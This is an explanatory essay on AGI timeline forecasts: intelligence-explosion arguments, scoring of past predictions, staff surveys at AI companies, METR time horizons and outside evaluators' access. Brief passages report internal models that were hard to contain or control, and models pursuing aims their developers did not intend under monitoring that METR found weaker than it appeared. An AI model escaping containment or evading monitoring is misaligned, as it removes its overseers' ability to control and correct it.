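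Errors also affect the two models' forecasts differently. In Sandberg's simulation, a mistake about scanning doesn't change the date in any run where hardware or neuroscience still arrives last. In the AI Futures Model, faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, so a small mistake about this feedback loop can grow.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about that loop. They discussed it in November 2026 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel summarises their main disagreement as the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil says "10-20%" over the next three years.

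Erdil is talking about a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data, and each improvement helps them find the next. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 30% less time than the last, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each later one takes 20% longer instead, ten doublings take about 26 years.

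The *AI 2027* model used a ratio close to the first case. With Lifland's median inputs, the December 2025 model gave the second case, at least if better choices of experiment were the only source of progress. Its uncertainty was wide enough that doublings got faster in 38% of runs. Measuring the ratio would settle much of the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil, but Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in an explosion.

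Erdil is the lead author of another model, GATE, which combines forecasts of AI progress with a model of the economy. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE gives AGI in 2034 with its median inputs. Patel reports that Erdil's own median for full automation is 2040. Some of the gap may come from the difference between AGI and full automation. But Lifland's date also differed from his model's output, and both forecasters seem to treat a model as only one consideration among several.

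The two probabilities are therefore easier to understand as betting odds than as calculated results. Erdil's 20% means odds of four to one against an explosion, and Kokotajlo's figure means slightly better than even odds. Patel says they agreed that this was not a huge difference, and a government deciding whether to prepare might reasonably do the same with either number. The difference is larger as a judgement about the evidence. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence that is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 10% to 50% would require evidence that is nine times as likely. A company could look for such evidence by holding its computing power fixed and timing how quickly its AI systems improve their own methods.

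## How accurate the forecasts have been

The accuracy of both surveys and forecasting models depends on people's judgement. People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Many of those dates are still to come, and the others have passed without it. So far, researchers can only score forecasts of smaller events, such as a quiz match or next year's test results.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

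The best-known study of old predictions is by Armstrong and Sotala. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a poll, so a poll of many experts counted the same as one journalist's guess.

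The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about the forecasters. One is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death, so the theory failed.

The other theory, that people always predict human-level AI is about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found nothing in the data to suggest that experts predicted the date better than other people.

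Sarma and colleagues repeated that conclusion in 2026, but the comparison behind it contains a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the dataset recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were an expert. One of the options was "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on an expert's opinion. Armstrong and Sotala apparently took it to mean that the forecaster was an expert, and they agree that this was an error. An AI researcher who supported a prediction with a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appear in both the expert and non-expert groups.

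Armstrong then produced new figures, with the predictions sorted by the forecaster's field:

| Group | Put AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Put AI 75 or more years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but people who work on AI seem to differ from outsiders. This difference isn't evidence that they forecast better, since optimists are more likely to take up AGI research. The collected forecasts don't reveal who is more accurate either, because every predicted date that had passed was wrong.

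The failed predictions are also a skewed sample. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away, so the failures exclude anyone who expected a longer wait. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a corrected version of the collection, includes only six predictions from before 1980, which probably gave shorter waits than later ones. The 67 people who answered the 1972 questionnaire expected a longer wait than those six predictions gave, so the early field's reputation for optimism may come largely from public predictions by a few people.

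### Watson on *Jeopardy!*

The conference poll that Sandberg and Bostrom ran on 16 January 2011 asked whether IBM's computer Watson would beat the all-time human champions of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz that relies on puns and general knowledge. Watson won the match a month later. The median respondent had given it a 64.5% chance of winning, and individual answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

On the Brier score, where lower is better, the median answer gets

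(1 − 0.645)² ≈ 0.13

The most doubtful respondent scored 0.49 and the most confident 0.01.

Philosophers gave the lowest median, 50%. The mixed group of other academics and businesspeople gave the highest, 70%, which was above the AI specialists' median, though the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. One respondent mistook a training match for the real one and wrote that Watson had already won. So there was some public evidence of Watson's strength, which others at the conference may have missed or given little weight.

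One match can't show whether the median estimate of 64.5% was good. The estimate was about right if Watson would have won about two-thirds of such matches, and too low if it would have won nineteen out of twenty, but Watson was likely to win this match in either case.

### The 2022 tournament

A larger test comes from the 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters failed to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. Its 169 participants also answered questions about the near future, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

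| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the three test scores, the average Brier scores are

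experts: (0.786² + 0.75² + 0.565²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.50

superforecasters: (0.907² + 0.928² + 0.799²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

Both groups did worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, and the superforecasters did much worse.

The comparison with 0.25 is a little unfair, however. A test score is a number, so the Institute had to turn each forecast into the probability of an event, and its summary doesn't explain how. The obvious choice is the probability that AI systems would score at least as high as they did. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the true score would sometimes land near the top of the forecast range and sometimes near the bottom, so this probability would be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The forecaster's average Brier score would then be one third.

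On that reading, the experts' 0.50 is disappointing but could easily be bad luck. If the three results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give them an average probability as low as the experts' about 12% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' less than 1% of the time. But the same improvements in language models raised all three scores, so the results were not independent. If they always moved together, the chances would be about 30% for the experts and 12% for the superforecasters. Three related questions are too few to show that either group is generally bad at forecasting AI, although the Olympiad result also suggests this.

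The experts may have scored better on AI because they were hopeful about their own subject and progress happened to be fast, rather than because they understood it better. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them less accurate. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

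Across all questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Typical individuals did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

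### Forecasts a year or two ahead

Forecasters have sometimes done much better. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of AI researchers, argued that technical progress can be regular even when individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. It also suggested using the survey's near-term milestones to check the experts' accuracy later. After ChatGPT launched, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey's 32 milestones and concluded that the experts as a group had got the pace "just right".

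Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about most of the forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast was furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than forecast.

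The FrontierMath forecast looks less like shared knowledge when compared with another forecast of the same test. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his forecast was higher than most panelists'. Epoch AI's respondents had expected a higher score than that by the end of 2025. The two groups may not have been asked about exactly the same set of problems, but they could see the same public results and still gave very different numbers. The score had reached 94% by September 2026.

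Some forecasts are clearly overconfident even before the outcome is known. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various AI results in 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some were nearly certain that labour would be fully automated by 2100 and others were nearly certain that it wouldn't, so both groups can't be right.

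### A Millennium Prize Problem

The expert panel began only in 2025, but some of its long-range questions have already been resolved. One was whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of $1 million. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 30% or less, and another quarter gave 81% or more. In November 2026, Anthropic helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. An expert who said 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, and one who said 81% gets 0.04.

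Other forecasts were further off. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. A median of 2054 doesn't rule out an early success, but if the chance were the same every year, it would imply only about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

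It is too early to rank forecasters on these results, though. A question with a 2040 deadline can be scored in 2026 only if the event has happened, because "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline. Early scoring therefore favours people who give high probabilities to everything. Someone who gave 81% to ten advances may look excellent now but much worse in 2040 if half of them haven't happened.

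### The time horizon at the end of 2026

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

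METR's next large update came on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can do doubles every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is probably a 50% horizon, which METR usually gives first, so it isn't directly comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours.

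Two rough estimates of the 80% horizon are both well above 3.4 hours. The first uses the best horizons in the spring, which were about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. At that ratio of eight, a 40-hour week at 50% would correspond to about 5 hours at 80%. The second starts from Mythos's 80% horizon and doubles it every 3.6 months, which gives nearly 11 hours by late November. At that pace, the horizon would have grown from Mythos's result to the experts' end-of-year forecast in about two weeks.

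The gap between 5 and 11 hours shows how hard it has become to find the right answer. METR warned in the spring, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its collection had too few long tasks. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

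Independent analysts have found that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make any given horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend from the shorter tasks could therefore have been right for a partly wrong reason.

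Even people who work closely with these measurements have struggled to forecast them. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. If it was 40 hours in late November and is still doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of the year, well above the January forecast but also well below the revised one.

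### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In an October 2026 article drawing on several of these records, Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18.

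| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

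Todd explains the errors by noting that forecasters in early 2025 couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is sensible under uncertainty but makes all the forecasts too low if the faster trend continues. Anyone else who reasoned this way will have made the same errors on every question, so five misses in one direction may come from a single misjudgement.

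The comparison has other limits. The groups did not all answer the same questions. Panelists answered fixed questions with numbers, whereas leaders made public statements in their own words, usually without a probability. Todd compares central forecasts with results but doesn't calculate a common score. He also chose the examples, and some of the forecasts he grades are his own, though he reports his misses. Most of the examples concern quantities that grew quickly, which favours whoever expected the fastest growth.

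The leaders' record looks much worse in a different selection of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those had failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth failure was a 2016 prediction about radiologists by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The only success was a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

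The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. The Ledger also looks for the "loudest" predictions, and people are more likely to notice a bold claim than a cautious one. Five cases chosen this way can't show how often leaders are right.

Todd's rule of thumb is also very loose, because it allows for AGI to arrive on time or take up to three times as long as forecast. Under this rule, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would mean AGI arrives between late 2028 and late 2035. Nobody has tested the rule over such long periods.

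### From test scores to AGI

The 2022 tournament offers no sign that accuracy in forecasting test scores and revenue identifies the people who are right about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought various long-term disasters were. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of opinions on those dangers as the rest.

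Sarma and colleagues attribute the problem to the lack of resolved forecasts about AGI. They say that AI researchers know the subject but have no special training in forecasting, that superforecasters have the opposite strengths, and that there is no evidence on how much weight to give each group. The 2022 results provide a little evidence, since experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the AI questions were few and closely related.

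Leaders may also owe some of their accuracy to influence. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can help make them come true. Gordon Moore, whose 1965 observation about computer chips became an industry target, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A chief executive who predicts higher spending on AI can approve some of that spending. This kind of accuracy may not extend to AGI, which may still require ideas that an executive can't produce on demand.

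Forecasts of the route to AGI have been tested even less. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would all keep working until 2028: training on more data, training by trial and error, letting models think for longer, and giving them better tools. All four have so far. But a sceptic about scaling could accept that forecast and still believe AGI needs something else. The neuroscientists' dates for emulating a worm, a mouse and a person are all still untested.

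In 2016 Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. The Ledger graded the prediction on jobs, so its grade doesn't show how well AI could read scans by 2021. Hinton could have been right about the technology and still misjudged whether hospitals would need fewer radiologists. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, but because nearly all of them agreed, that success doesn't show who forecasts better.

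The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence in the experts' favour, because they gave the outcome nine times as much probability. If he doesn't, the result will be almost no help in judging which group to trust on later dates, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts 91%, a ratio of only about 1.09.

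## Secrecy and what laboratory staff know

Past forecasts can't yet show whose AGI dates to trust, but the people who build the leading systems may have better evidence than others. They use new models before the public does, and their companies keep many results secret. If secrecy were the main cause of disagreement about AGI, researchers would largely agree once they had all seen the same results. A theorem about shared beliefs gives the conditions under which they should agree.

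### Aumann's agreement theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the theorem in his 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree*. It applies to two people who start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Each then learns different things and revises those probabilities correctly. If their new estimates for an event are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

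To see why, suppose one person says 80% and the other 30%. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, the first person says 80%, whatever that person has privately learned, so the event has an 80% chance across the whole set. The same reasoning applied to the second person gives 30%. But both figures are for the same event, over the same set of situations, with the same prior, so they can't differ.

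Each person would treat the other's number as evidence. The one who said 30% would realise that the other had probably seen something encouraging, and the one who said 80% would realise that the other had probably seen something discouraging. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two such people keep announcing their revised estimates, they reach the same number after a finite number of rounds, provided that each could have learned only a finite number of things.

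They may still agree without having shared what they know. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private and then estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50% whatever their own coin shows, so the estimates are equal and neither person learns anything from the other's. If they showed each other the coins, they would know whether the coins match.

Rival laboratories don't meet most of the theorem's conditions. Their researchers have different priors, since some think AGI needs only more computing power and others think it needs an undiscovered idea. Companies keep internal estimates private, and the date a chief executive publicly predicts for AGI is also a message to investors and recruits, so rivals can't tell how much evidence supports it. The laboratories also often mean different things by AGI. People tend to give other forecasters' opinions less weight than the theorem requires,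 as the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament seem to have done.

### Two positive tests

Averaging laboratories' estimates can mislead an outsider even when the laboratories have the same prior. Suppose everyone gives a new training method a 20% chance of scaling, meaning it keeps working on much larger models. Two laboratories test it in private. Methods that scale pass the test 80% of the time and those that don't pass 20% of the time, so a pass is four times as likely if the method scales (a likelihood ratio of 4).

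A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, and each pass multiplies the odds by 4:

after one pass: 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50%

after two passes: 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 80%

If a method passes both laboratories' tests, each laboratory estimates a 50% chance that it scales. A survey would report an average of 50% and full agreement, although the combined evidence supports 80%. Out of 1,000 such methods, 200 scale, and 128 of these pass both tests. Of the 800 that don't scale, 32 pass both. So 128 of the 160 methods that pass both tests scale, which is 80%.

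The laboratories wouldn't have to reveal their tests to reach this number. A failed test would have lowered a laboratory's estimate to about 6%, so a rival that hears an honest "50%" can infer that the test succeeded. An outsider can infer this too, but only if they know the prior and the quality of the tests.

The 80% also depends on the tests being independent. Suppose both laboratories use some of the same test data, and half the time the second result repeats the first. Two passes then raise the chance to only 60%. Unpublished failures matter even more. If two other laboratories ran the test, failed and told nobody, the four results cancel out and the chance returns to 20%.

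### What Anthropic's staff expect

AI companies rarely publish what their employees believe, but in October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares a poll of its staff with a survey of American adults.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their own job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
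| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030, implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The staff sample was 1,334 people from every department, including lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. The other sample was 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel. 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, describes how the two polls differed. Pollsters weighted the adults' answers to match the population, but Anthropic didn't weight its staff's. Adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Including them would lower the adults' 39% to between 31% and 34%.

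The 91% covers only the employees who responded. If half the company had taken part, for example, the share of all staff who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could be from about 46% to 96%. Even 46% is above the adults' 39%, so non-response alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The gap in dates may be smaller than these percentages suggest. If the expected dates in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, the two averages need to be only about five years apart for 91% of one group and 39% of the other to expect the discovery by 2030. The gap may also be narrowing, since the share of adults expecting it by then had risen from 39% to 44% when the pollsters repeated the question in September.

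### What they see at work

Anthropic's employees have experience that most people lack. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Sina's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, who thinks Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI.

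But people can misread this kind of experience. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers in various organisations how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. AI makes some minor tasks so easy that people do more of them without adding much value. An eightfold increase in code could therefore go with a much smaller increase in research progress.

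METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### A safety decision based on sixteen people

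Anthropic has also used staff opinions to judge whether a model was dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because the model was too good at them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail.

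The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or 1%. That difference matters a great deal in a safety assessment, and METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

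Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. Anthropic had also told employees on the form that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had only summaries of those conversations.

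METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had reported the model automating an important field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. In this case, public evidence persuaded METR more than insiders' opinions did.

The case also complicates the idea that insiders exaggerate for financial reasons. A company benefits from the belief that its models will soon transform the world when it is raising money, but from the belief that a model can't yet do anything dangerous when it wants to release that model. The same employees could have reasons to give a high estimate in one survey and a low one in another.

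### Hassabis and Legg

Company leaders see the widest range of internal results. In the autumn of 2026, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of what is now Google DeepMind, both gave dates for AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports Legg's forecast.

| | Hassabis, October 2026 | Legg, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is to arrive | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | "Minimal AGI", which can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can |
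| When | Within two to three years | Before 2028 |
| How likely | No figure given | Over 50%, provisionally 65% |

Legg and Hassabis may not disagree at all, even though their forecasts look about a year or two apart, because they define AGI differently. Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human could pass that test, so a system could easily meet Legg's definition in 2027 but not Hassabis's until 2029.

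Legg's forecast is easier to check because it has a deadline and a probability. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave a probability distribution for human-level AGI with a mean of 2028. Chatbots like ChatGPT were more than a decade away, so he can't have based that date on today's unreleased models. What he has seen since may have made him more confident, but it has barely changed the date.

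### How far ahead insiders can see

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders know little more. Anthropic's August risk report covered a model that the company had kept internal, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could only guess why in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He suggested that the model might have been built for specialised internal tasks, or that Anthropic might have thought it too dangerous to release or worried that it would speed up competitors.

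"Far more powerful" is hard to turn into a date, but METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate. The length of tasks that AI can do has recently doubled every 3.6 months, so a model six months ahead of the public ones should handle tasks about three times as long. Outsiders who extend the public trend will already expect such a model to exist, so its existence gives them no reason to change their dates.

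Insiders learn something new only when a model departs from the trend. Suppose an unreleased model can do tasks ten times as long as the trend implies. At the current rate at which task length doubles, that brings every later milestone forward by about a year. But the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts AGI around 2050, roughly twenty years after Hassabis does. One such model can't close that gap unless it also changes people's view of how fast progress will be or what AGI requires.

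Evidence about the rate of progress can have a much larger effect. The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply in November after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate. Companies can observe this rate directly, so it may be the most valuable information they hold. Sarma and colleagues similarly think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and they want laboratories to measure this in a standard way.

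### Knowledge, selection and money

Inside knowledge is one possible reason for the gap between staff and outsiders. Sina points out that Anthropic's employees often try models before release and have larger budgets for using AI. But if access to stronger models explained their optimism, employees should also rate AI's current abilities more highly than outsiders do. Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups had similar views of AI's current abilities and disagreed mainly about the future. This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because adults who know little about AI may overrate the public models by about as much as the unreleased ones are better.

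Differences in people's jobs explain some of the gap. Many American workers do manual or service work, and those in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the least of their work. People in technology, business and finance expected it to take over more, as did Anthropic's staff. This explanation applies mainly to the question about people's own work, since the date of a Nobel-level discovery by AI doesn't obviously depend on the respondent's job.

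Selection probably matters too, because people who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to apply to a company that builds it, just as optimists were more likely to attend the early AGI conferences. Staff also have a financial interest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, and any employee who owns shares gains if investors expect powerful AI soon. Employees can be sincere about their forecasts and still find it easier to stay confident in them when they would profit from being right.

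Some of what insiders say would be surprising from people promoting a product. Most of Anthropic's staff thought that American unemployment would exceed 12% in 2030, compared with 4.2% now. According to Axios, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their strongest models can be released safely, a view that could cost both companies a great deal of money. These statements make deliberate salesmanship a less likely explanation, but they still imply that the models are very powerful, so staff may still be biased about the models' capabilities.

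A company could separate these explanations by asking new employees for their forecasts on their first day and again after six months of access to internal models. If their forecasts already differed from the public's on the first day, that would point to selection. Any later change would reflect what they had learned, along with the influence of their colleagues and their shares. Comparing shareholders with employees who had no shares, or had sold them, would help to isolate the effect of owning shares.

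### Colleagues who see the same data

Secrecy can't be the only cause of disagreement, because people inside the same organisation disagree too. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. The employees in the Axios story disagree about whether the problems with their models can be fixed or training should stop.

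Forecasts also differ within Google DeepMind, where Legg gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 and Ege Erdil, a researcher, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is much harder, and the two men may not have seen all the same results, but a gap of more than twelve years would be surprising if the company's internal evidence settled the question.

Different priors are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose two colleagues see the two positive tests in the earlier example, but one initially gave the method a 5% chance of scaling and the other gave it 50%. The two tests multiply each person's odds by 16, which raises the first estimate to 46% and the second to 94%. After both have seen all the evidence, the gap between them has grown from 45 percentage points to 48.

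Two more passes would bring their estimates to 93% and nearly 100%, so enough strong evidence brings people's estimates closer together. If colleagues who can see everything still disagree about AGI, the secret results are probably not strong evidence about when it will arrive. They might also interpret the same result differently. One may think a model that completes a week of programming is close to AGI, while another may think it is only a better programming tool.

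### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators have begun to get access to private evidence. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, though it didn't do so or remove anything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot project covering several developers, the companies had no right to approve the final text. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

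In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

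Such access can change an evaluator's mind. In October, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger from models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The public version left out some examples, and after seeing them METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR now works inside two rival companies, so in principle it could combine evidence that neither has seen in full. An evaluator who knew both results in the two-test example could publish the 80% without describing either test, but a rival who knew the prior could infer from it that both tests were positive. Confidentiality rules strict enough to prevent this would also stop the evaluator from publishing the most useful number.

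Companies could reveal more about themselves without outside help. METR wants them to run better internal surveys, with larger samples and questions about the value of people's work instead of its speed. It also suggests asking managers, who may judge the gains more soberly than their staff do. Sarma and colleagues warn that no company will want to go first, because competitors could use the results and regulators might react to them. They suggest the industry agree on common measures or governments arrange the exchange. They also think forecasting organisations should be independent of the companies whose future they predict.

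### Perplexity as a common measure

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

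perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

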